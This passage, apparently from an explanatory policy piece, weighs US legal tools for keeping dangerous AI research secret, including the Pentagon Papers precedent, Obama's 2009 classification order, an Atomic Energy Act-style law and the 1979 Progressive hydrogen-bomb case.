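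A ban on publishing research would face the greatest difficulty. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against stopping publication in advance. The government could instead try to classify AI research, though President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and generally excludes basic science. Officials could use the order for work they fund or direct, but they would need some other authority for a discovery made privately at OpenAI or Anthropic.

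Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. A similar law for AI could limit how many people know a dangerous method, and it would be most useful just after a breakthrough inside one company. It would also disrupt ordinary work. Security clearances normally go only to citizens, while frontier companies employ many researchers from abroad, some of whom might leave and take their knowledge with them. Outside evaluators such as METR would need clearances too, and could be committing a crime if they published a finding that contained secret information.

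Courts have barely tested even the nuclear law. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. Readers could not build a hydrogen bomb from it because they lacked the plutonium and the industry. If somebody published a way to train a dangerous AI on a few ordinary chips, many readers would already have the equipment to do it.
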